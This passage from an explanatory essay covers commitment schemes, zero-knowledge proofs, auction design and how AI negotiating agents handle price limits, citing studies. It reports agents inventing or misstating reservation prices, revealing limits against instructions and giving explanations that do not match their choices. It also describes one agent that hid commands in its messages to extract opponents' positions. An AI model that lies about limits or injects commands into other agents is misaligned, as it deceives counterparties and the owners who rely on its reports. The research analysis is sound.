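Opening the commitment at the end of the game may be too late, for instance if the guesser pays for each guess. The host can prove some of its answers earlier by committing to each letter of "planet" separately, with a new nonce for each. When the guesser tries "A", the host opens the commitment to the third letter. It also has to prove that none of the other five letters is an "A", without opening their commitments. If the guesser then tries "D", the host has to prove that the word contains no "D", again without opening any more commitments.

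This calls for a zero-knowledge proof. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes this as an exchange of messages that gives very convincing, though not certain, evidence that a statement is true and that the other party can prove it, while revealing nothing else about the proof.

In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026) show how a seller can commit to a secret price and later prove that a buyer's offer is below it, without revealing the price. The same method works for a guessing game. Suppose the host has committed to 11, chosen from the whole numbers 0 to 15, and the guesser asks whether the number is above 8. The host can answer yes and prove it without revealing the number.

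In binary, 11 is 1011. The host commits to each of the four digits separately, using two public numbers, $g$ and $h$, and a different random exponent $\rho$ for each digit:

$$\text{for a 0: } C = g^{\rho} \qquad\qquad \text{for a 1: } C = h^{\rho}$$

All of this arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime. The guesser can't tell from $C$ whether the host started from $g$ or $h$. The host knows an exponent for only one of them, and finding one for the other would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is too hard for today's computers. The host can therefore prove that a digit is 1 by proving that it knows an exponent for $h$.

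A number above 8 is at least 9, or 1001 in binary. The four-digit binary numbers from 1001 up are exactly those that start with a 1 and have at least one more 1. So the host proves that it knows an exponent for $h$ for the first digit, and also for at least one of the other three. A standard procedure lets it prove the second part without revealing which of the three it is. The guesser learns only that the number is above 8.

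Canetti and colleagues say a smartwatch could do the calculations in their examples. They expect software to handle the mathematics, just as a browser handles encryption and shows the user a lock icon. A model hosting a game would likewise leave the proofs to a program.

A zero-knowledge proof needs an exact statement to prove, and Canetti and colleagues note that many potential uses lack one. "The number is above 8" is exact, but a simulated patient's answer about a cough is exact only if the host has also committed to a table that lists the symptoms of every illness.

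Most games don't need any of this if both players trust a program to hold the word and work out the answers. The program can be like the one described in the previous section, but somebody other than the host has to run it, and whoever does can leak the secret. Canetti and colleagues retell a story about the poet Goethe, who wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for a poem. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price, and the publisher was to make an offer without knowing it. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that and no more.

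For a quiz or a classroom exercise, a trusted program is the better choice. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the trouble when the players have nobody they both trust, or when the secret has to stay hidden after the game. For example, a seller whose price was too high for one buyer may not want the next buyer to know what it was.

### Why it pays to bid last

A sealed-bid auction is a game of simultaneous moves. Suppose a bidder would pay up to £100 for a painting, and the winner pays their own bid. If the bidder sees that the highest rival bid is £70, they can bid £71 and save £29.

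The auctioneer, too, can gain from seeing the bids. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. You can safely bid the full amount the item is worth to you, because your own bid doesn't set the price you pay. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) gives the example of two bids of 5 and 10. The winner should pay 5, but an auctioneer who has read both bids can charge 9 by claiming that somebody else bid 9, and the winner has no way to check.

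A model that runs an auction could overcharge in this way without any plan to cheat. Suppose it announces that it has set a secret minimum price, but nothing in its input records one. When it later has to state the minimum, it generates the number from text that includes the bids. If the highest bid is 10, the model may be as likely to give a minimum of 9 as a minimum of 5.

Cryptocurrencies have the same problem on a large scale. Users bid to have their transactions included in the next block of the shared record, and the miner who puts the block together acts as the auctioneer. Shi, Chung and Wu (2022), in *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design?*, point out that miners can read the bids, add their own and make private deals with bidders. They study auctions that a group of miners runs instead, as a joint computation on hidden bids. Everyone then has to bid without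 having seen the honest users' bids, and no single miner can pick the winners. This allows some fair auctions that would otherwise be impossible, but the miners still can't earn any money from an auction in which neither a single bidder nor a miner and a bidder working together can gain by cheating.

### Fines for refusing to open a bid

Ferreira and Weinberg's auction needs only commitments and two rounds of messages. In the first round, each bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment to a bid, and the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to all the bidders. In the second, the bidders open their commitments, and the auctioneer forwards the opened bids. Because all the commitments are made before any are opened, nobody can choose a bid after seeing the others.

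The auction also needs a rule for unopened bids, since a bidder may lose their connection or try to block the sale. The obvious rule, counting these bids as zero, lets the auctioneer commit to fake bids under invented names and, after seeing the real bids, open only the fake ones that raise the price.

Ferreira and Weinberg illustrate this with a single real buyer, who values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a minimum price of 1. An honest auctioneer always gets 1. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of 2. If the buyer bids 2, the auctioneer opens the fake bid, and the buyer wins the tie and pays 2. If the buyer bids 1, the auctioneer leaves the fake bid closed and sells for 1.

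Their remedy is to fine anyone who doesn't open a bid and give the money to the winner. With a fine of 1, an auctioneer who leaves the fake bid closed receives 1 and pays it back.

| Auctioneer | Income if the buyer bids 1 | Income if the buyer bids 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fake bid of 2, no fine | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fake bid of 2, fine of 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The size of the fine needed depends on how much buyers might be willing to pay. If very high valuations are rare enough, a fine equal to the best minimum price for that buyer removes any gain from cheating, however many bidders there are. But Ferreira and Weinberg describe a case in which no fine is large enough. Suppose the chance that a buyer values the item at $x$ or more is $1/x$, so that an honest auctioneer can earn 1 on average. An auctioneer who commits to ten enormous fake bids, spaced far apart, can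 earn at least 9.8 on average. The buyer hardly ever bids high enough for the auctioneer to owe a fine, but when that happens, the price is huge.

In practice, the bidders would also have to pay a deposit in advance, because an invented bidder who owes a fine can simply disappear.

Hiding and binding don't prevent copying either. In one well-known scheme, a bidder can multiply a rival's commitment by a public number to turn it into a commitment to the rival's bid plus 2. The bidder doesn't know either bid at that point, but when the rival opens their commitment, the bidder learns everything needed to open the altered one, and wins by 2. Ferreira and Weinberg therefore assume a scheme that rules out such changes. With hashes, a bidder can still copy a rival's whole commitment and later copy the opening, which produces a tie. Including each bidder's name in the hashed text prevents this.

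### What an opened commitment doesn't prove

When a host opens a commitment correctly, the guesser knows that the host fixed the word before the game, but not how the host chose it. A host that commits to "planet" in every game, with a new nonce each time, passes every check. If the players want a random word, they can draw it jointly, as Alice and Bob flip their coin.

A joint draw doesn't help with a bid, because a bid is supposed to reflect what the item is worth to the bidder. A bidder who would pay £80 for a painting can still commit to £50 and open that commitment successfully. In a second-price auction they have no reason to do this, since a lower bid could lose them the painting without reducing the price they would pay if they won. But this incentive to bid sincerely comes entirely from the payment rule, not from the commitment.

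Bargaining usually has no such rule. If two agents negotiate over a used car and exchange hashed bids, the hashes can show that neither agent changed its bid after seeing the other's, but not that either bid was the agent's real limit. The seller's agent could commit to a lowest price of £5,000 when the owner would accept £4,000. The hash would match, but the agent's claim that it can't go any lower would still be false.

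## Reservation prices in bargaining between agents

Suppose a seller's agent claims it can't go below £5,000. If the owner would accept £4,000, the agent is misstating a real limit. If the owner never mentioned a price, the agent has invented one. The buyer hears the same claim either way, but an agent with a real limit should refuse offers below £4,000, and an agent that invented its limit may not.

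### Where an agent's limit comes from

An owner can set an agent's reservation price by writing it into the agent's private instructions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price, and Anthropic put the answers into the instructions of that person's Claude agent. The agents then traded real belongings without consulting anyone.

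An agent can also calculate its limit from facts. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who can buy a kilogram of rice elsewhere for $2.00 and so has no reason to pay this seller more. If the price elsewhere stays in the agent's input, the agent can recalculate its limit at every turn without retaining the result.

Suppose a buyer's agent is told only to get a good price on a lamp, and the seller asks for the buyer's maximum. The agent may answer "£75" because that is a plausible reply. If nothing fixes the number for later turns, the answer is a faked commitment.

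Assigned and calculated limits aren't faked, but they can fail in other ways. An agent can reveal its limit to the other side or accept a price worse than the limit. It can also change the limit without good reason. For example, a buyer that has worked out what a car is worth may raise its figure because the seller claims, without evidence, that similar cars have become more expensive.

### A limit that moves towards the asking price

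Suppose a lamp is worth £100 to the buyer and £60 to the seller, so any price in between benefits both. The buyer's agent doesn't know the £100 figure. It announces a limit of £75, and the seller asks for £90.

Unlike a secret word in Hangman, the £75 is in the transcript, so the agent can read it at its next turn and could stick to it. But people often bluff about their limits, and nothing in the agent's input shows whether this £75 was a bluff. If the agent's instructions had set its limit at £100, it would know that the £75 was a bluff.

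Assume, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the agent generates a new limit each turn, halfway between its last one and the seller's price. After the seller has held out for £90 $n$ times, the limit is

$$L_n = 90 - \frac{15}{2^n}$$

The seller's profit is this price minus £60. A delayed profit is usually worth less, so the table also shows its value if each extra round reduces it by a tenth.

| Times the seller has held out | Moving limit | Profit | Profit after delay | Profit after delay if the limit stays at £75 |
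|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £75.00 | £15.00 | £15.00 | £15.00 |
| 1 | £82.50 | £22.50 | £20.25 | £13.50 |
| 2 | £86.25 | £26.25 | £21.26 | £12.15 |
| 3 | £88.13 | £28.13 | £20.50 | £10.94 |
| 4 | £89.06 | £29.06 | £19.07 | £9.84 |

If waiting is free, the seller should hold out as long as possible. If delay has a cost, the seller should hold out twice and sell for £86.25. Against a fixed limit, the seller should accept £75 at once. The seller doesn't need to know the agent's rule in advance, because a "limit" that rises from £75 to £82.50 after one refusal reveals it.

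If a more ambitious seller asked for £150, the agent's next limit would be £112.50, which is more than the lamp is worth to its owner.

The fixed limit can also prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. If the lamp were worth £80 to the seller, a buyer who never went above £75 would lose a deal with £20 of gains to share. The moving limit would reach £82.50 after one refusal, and the seller could accept.

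### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains why a buyer can benefit from being unable to pay more. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe he would pay at most $16,000. Schelling advises the buyer to "make it true" by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, so he would rather walk away. If the seller can see the bet and knows the buyer can't cancel it, the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

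The seller might still offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. In another of Schelling's examples, the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorized $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. A software agent with a hard limit is in a similar position, except that the seller normally can't see its instructions. A hidden limit of £75 prevents the lamp buyer's agent from overpaying, but the seller may still hold out for £90. Schelling calls a commitment that the other side can't see and understand "a needless surrender of flexibility".

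He also distinguishes bargainers who can only assert a reservation price from those who can create one by binding themselves. A limit therefore doesn't have to exist before the negotiation starts, and inventing one later is a problem only when nothing holds the agent to it. If an agent sets a limit of £75 halfway through, and its software then rejects any higher price, the limit is real from that point on.

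A concession can also expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side doubt the next one. A buyer who raises a "final" offer from £75 to £82.50 will have trouble convincing anyone that £82.50 is final. Schelling recommends having an excuse ready, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the other side will find persuasive. Language models are good at producing such reinterpretations, which could make an invented limit harder to recognize.

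Making a binding commitment to a price limit is risky if both sides can do it. If the buyer of a lamp commits to paying at most £75 and the seller commits to accepting at least £85, they can't trade, although both would have preferred a price of £80 to no deal.

### Private values and lost trades

Even without such tactics, some worthwhile trades fail because neither side knows what the item is worth to the other. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no bargaining rules can meet three conditions together without an outside subsidy if the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap and neither range has gaps. The conditions are that both sides do best by reporting their values honestly, neither expects to lose by taking part, and the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

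They illustrate this with values that are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, which can be 0 to 100 for the lamp. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, neither side can gain by changing strategy, and the prices are

$$\text{buyer: } \tfrac{2}{3}v_B + \tfrac{25}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{seller: } \tfrac{2}{3}v_S + 25$$

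where $v_B$ and $v_S$ are the values to the buyer and the seller. The lamp's buyer, with a value of £100, offers £75. The seller, with a value of £60, asks for £65, and they trade at £70. A seller with a value of £80 would ask for £78.33, and the deal would fail.

In this game, the two sides trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. They miss about 44% of worthwhile trades but only 16% of the total gains, since the missed trades are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other voluntary bargaining game has an equilibrium with higher average gains in this case.

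The £75 in this game follows from a value of £100 and would be the same whatever the seller asked for, although it looks like the agent's invented limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite explicitly assume that each side knows its own value when bargaining. An agent with an invented limit has no value to report honestly, so their results can't predict what it will do. Its owner still has a value, but the agent can't act on that value without knowing it.

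Schelling's bet also relies on the buyer's valuation of the house staying fixed. A forfeit of $5,000 is enough because the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. If the seller could persuade the buyer that it was worth $25,000, the buyer might pay $18,000 and accept the forfeit. However, the buyer can create the limit during the negotiation, which Myerson and Satterthwaite's model doesn't consider.

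### Bluffing with and without a limit

Some negotiators regard a false "that's my limit" as an accepted part of bargaining, since both sides expect such claims and don't fully believe them. Others call it deception, because the speaker wants the other side to act on a false statement. Much depends on whether the listener knows the custom. A car dealer does, but a customer who asks a shop's chatbot for its lowest price may take the answer literally.

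Schelling distinguishes lying about facts, such as one's income, from purely tactical fooling. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20, the seller knows this, and the buyer still insists on paying no more than $16. If the seller gives in, it isn't clear that the buyer fooled anyone. The buyer may have been firmly resolved, or may not have known what to do if the tactic failed.

A software agent's bluff is easier to identify. If its instructions set a limit of £100 and it states a limit of £75, anyone who can read the instructions can see that the statement is false. The agent may raise its offers later, but it still has a reason to stop at £100. If the instructions set no limit, the agent is falsely claiming to have one, and there is no true figure to compare with the £75. A rule against misstating limits would therefore be hard to apply to such an agent, but a rule against claiming nonexistent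 limits would cover it, provided somebody keeps a record of the real ones.

### Experiments with assigned limits

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain over ten cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each model played 320 negotiations against a copy of itself. Negotiations lasted up to six rounds. In each round, the buyer and seller both sent a message and named a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. In some negotiations, one agent knew both reservation prices while the other knew only its own and the range of the opponent's.

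GPT-5.2, one of the five models, also judged how truthful the agents were about their own limits, on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. Misleading but technically true statements scored 1, and withholding information without lying scored 2. Agents that knew both limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Outright lies were rare, but in one negotiation a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a lowest price about $1 above its real one. The seller's instructions included the real price, so it was bluffing rather than making up for a missing limit.

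Agents didn't benefit from misleading the other side. Buyers who didn't know the seller's limit got between 58% and 70% of the available gain, and sellers who didn't know the buyer's limit got between 62% and 68%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the better-informed agents gave way to the other side's ambitious opening prices. The lamp buyer similarly moved towards £90, but the agents in this study had limits that could stop them.

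For every model and condition, at least 97.5% of the negotiations ended in a deal. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the ranges of the sellers' and buyers' limits didn't overlap. The seller's limit for rice was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so every pair could have agreed on $2.10.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its profit. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. With one of the two training methods, the seller pushed the average price above an untrained buyer's reservation price, and the buyer accepted a loss.

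Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured how often agents breach their price limits in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025). Nine models, all now old, negotiated with one another and with themselves over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller knew the product's estimated wholesale price and had instructions not to sell below it. The buyer had instructions to reject any deal above its budget, which was set at one of five levels ranging from 80% of the wholesale price to 120% of the retail price.

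| Model | Deals above the buyer's budget | Deals below the seller's cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Overall, o3 was the strongest negotiator, but it went over budget more often than GPT-4o mini, so a model that bargains well doesn't necessarily stay within its budget. Buyers never went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price. Some recorded breaches may be errors, because another model, GPT-4o, decided from the conversation whether the two sides had agreed and at what price.

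Agents also reveal their price limits. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers disclosed a generous budget when the seller asked, received an offer near that figure, and accepted it even though it was above the retail price. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers running on three small OpenAI models often disclosed their reservation prices early, against their instructions.

Agents in Anthropic's employee market revealed their spending limits without being asked. One agent, whose owner had asked it to write like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, announced that it had "up to $100" for a bicycle. It then negotiated the price of a folding bike down from about $75 to $65, so the disclosure did little obvious harm. Another agent offered $3 for some ping-pong balls and said in the same message that it could spend up to $5.

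An opponent can also deliberately extract an agent's limit. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament of about 120,000 negotiations between agents running on GPT-4o mini, with instructions written by 253 people. The agent that won the most value for itself hid commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their positions, then pressed them for better terms. The instructions with the best combined results had the agent work out an acceptable price range and a walk-away point before negotiating, and protect this analysis from the other side. Such a limit lasts only as long as the software keeps the analysis in the agent's input.

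There is less evidence about drift in reservation prices. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) gives an example of a buyer that went back on its own position by proposing a price and then making lower offers. But an offer is not the same as a reservation price, and this buyer moved away from the seller's price.

Agents may also lose a lot by haggling for too long. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), model buyers and sellers with private information bargained over supply contracts. They reached agreement in 98% to 99% of cases and captured about 95% of the possible gains before losses from delay were subtracted, but only about 66% afterward. They took three rounds on average, whereas ideally rational players would have averaged one round if the buyer moved first and one and a half if the seller did.

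An agent's written explanation isn't a reliable guide to the reservation price it applies. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and other models, reports 11 cases in which an agent's explanation favored rejecting an offer but the agent accepted it. In another negotiation, a seller falsely said in public that it wouldn't gain at a certain price, and the buyer relied on this claim in its later explanation.

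### The missing evidence on invented limits

In all these studies of limits, the agents received either a limit in their instructions or the figures to work one out. No published experiments appear to test what an agent does when it has neither and makes up a limit. One reason may be that researchers need to know the real limit to score the result. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating skill, gives a buyer an exact reservation price, forbids it to accept anything higher, and scores it on the difference between that price and the agreed price.

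Larger simulations haven't filled the gap either. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which some agents represent customers who want a meal and others represent restaurants. Its experiments cover match quality, the number of search results, manipulation, and biases such as favouring the first offer.

Agents in the employee market sometimes made up details, because the interviews lasted less than ten minutes and didn't always produce much information. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent apologized for a late reply and blamed it on "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human chatting online. An agent that invents a house move could presumably invent a maximum price, but Anthropic didn't measure this.

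The guessing games give the best reason to expect that a buyer's invented price limit will change during bargaining. Models named different secret numbers as the conversation went on, and the offer of a charitable donation changed which number they gave. Researchers could test this with a buyer that has no limit in its instructions. After the buyer states a limit, they would continue the conversation in separate branches where the seller asks for £80, £90 or £150, then ask for the limit again in each. If the answers rise with the seller's price, the limit the buyer first stated did not determine them. Repeating the test with a buyer that has a £75 limit in its instructions would show how much of the change is ordinary bluffing.

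### When both agents run on the same model

An invented limit may also be easy to guess. If the seller knows which model the lamp buyer's agent uses, the seller can give the same model a description of the lamp, tell it to buy one at a good price, and ask for its maximum, repeating this a hundred times. If the answer is "£75" sixty times, the seller has a good estimate of the buyer's agent's limit before the negotiation starts. This is plausible because models choose certain secret words and numbers much more often than others, though nobody seems to have tried it with prices.

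This doesn't work with an assigned limit of, say, £83, because the owner chose the number, so it doesn't reflect the model's tendencies. A calculated limit is safe only if the seller lacks some of the facts used to calculate it. The seller also has to guess the rest of the buyer's hidden instructions, and a wrong guess makes its estimate of the limit less accurate.

People have predictable limits too. Schelling points out that negotiations settle more readily on round numbers than on odd ones, so a seller might guess a limit of £75 without any model. But a seller can't rehearse the negotiation with an exact copy of a human buyer.

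The main experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues paired each model with a copy of itself. They don't show whether copies can guess each other's invented limits, because the researchers drew every limit at random and put it in the instructions.

### Checking the messages between agents

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose a program that sits between two agents and checks their messages. It works with A2A, a standard Google announced in 2025 for agents that delegate tasks to each other and negotiate. A2A specifies how messages travel but does not require negotiations to be fair or efficient. They add fixed formats for bargaining and auctions, and their program sends back any message that breaks the rules.

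Albayaydh and Zhao tested two Llama models, with 30 runs for each model and condition. In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as highly as the other good, and the two agents preferred different goods. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly produces 300. With free conversation, 90% of the smaller model's runs and 93% of the larger model's ended in a recorded agreement, compared with 100% for both models with fixed formats. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failures and found that two were real agreements their software had missed, so the formats helped less than the recorded difference suggests.

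The checking program mainly made results less variable. For the smaller model, it cut the standard deviation of efficiency (the share of the 400 that the agents achieved) from 0.152 to 0.083. For the larger model, the standard deviation fell only from 0.066 to 0.058, and average efficiency fell slightly, from 83.5% to 82.8%.

In the auction, three bidders were each assigned a value for the item, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. The bidder with the highest value won in every run. But the larger model's winning bids matched its assigned value in all 30 runs, and the smaller model's in only one, so checking only who won would have missed the difference. In another task, three agents had to divide up jobs, and they succeeded in one of 24 runs.

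Albayaydh and Zhao assigned all the values and didn't test haggling over a price. Their bargaining format does forbid an agent from making its own terms worse two turns in a row without stating a reason, a rule that the lamp buyer would break. However, honest negotiators also make successive concessions, and a model can easily supply a reason. The program would need a record of the agent's limit to tell a concession from a change in that limit. The auction format comes closer to providing one, because bidders submit a hash that commits them to their bids.

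### Code, spending mandates and mediators

The most direct protection against a breach is ordinary code that compares every offer with a stored limit. In the tournament in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), software keeps all agents within a permitted price range, including those that run on nine language models. A similar safeguard in *Who Should Know What?* blocked a losing trade between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5. It couldn't find them a better deal, and both received nothing, even though one of them had written that a mutually profitable price existed.

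The owner has to choose which price ceiling to enforce. A ceiling of £100 would not stop the lamp buyer's agent from going from £75 to £90. A ceiling of £75 would, but it might lose a seller who needs £80. If the code keeps the ceiling out of the model's input, the model also can't reveal it.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed digital records called mandates, which reveal any later tampering. An open mandate records the user's constraints and goals before the agent chooses a specific purchase. An earlier version of AP2 called this an Intent Mandate and meant it mainly for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

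A signed ceiling of £75 could work like the instructions from Schelling's board of directors, because the seller can verify that the agent has no authority to pay more. But the protocol has agents share one type of mandate, the Checkout Mandate, with the merchant. If it contains a ceiling of £100, the merchant can read it and ask for £100. The user also has to be unable, or visibly unwilling, to sign a second mandate for £90 when the seller refuses £75. Schelling's board can't change its instructions because it doesn't meet for several months, but a person with a phone can approve a new mandate in seconds.

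A mediator can use the limits without showing them to the other side. The buyer and seller each send it one sealed number, and it announces either a price or that there is no deal. If it set the price at the midpoint of £100 and £60, the price would be £80, but the buyer would have a reason to report a lower number and the seller a higher one. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe how a mediator can remove that reason by making these adjustments for them. It would convert honest reports of £100 and £60 into the £75 and £65 from the equilibrium above and set the price at £70. Neither side can gain by lying to this mediator, because any lie that helped would correspond to a better strategy in the original game, and in equilibrium there is none. Some worthwhile trades still fail, as the theorem implies.

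The secrecy ends once a deal succeeds, because a buyer who knows the mediator's method can work out the seller's £60 from the £70. The mediator also has to refuse second attempts after a failed deal. Otherwise, either side could keep submitting slightly better numbers until it found the other's limit.

An agent with no assigned limit could also take part, and the sealed number would at least stop its limit from moving towards the asking price. But the mediator can't tell whether the buyer's owner set a sealed £75 or the model made it up a moment earlier. If the model made it up, the lamp's buyer may still lose a deal worth making, because the model didn't take the owner's £100 into account.
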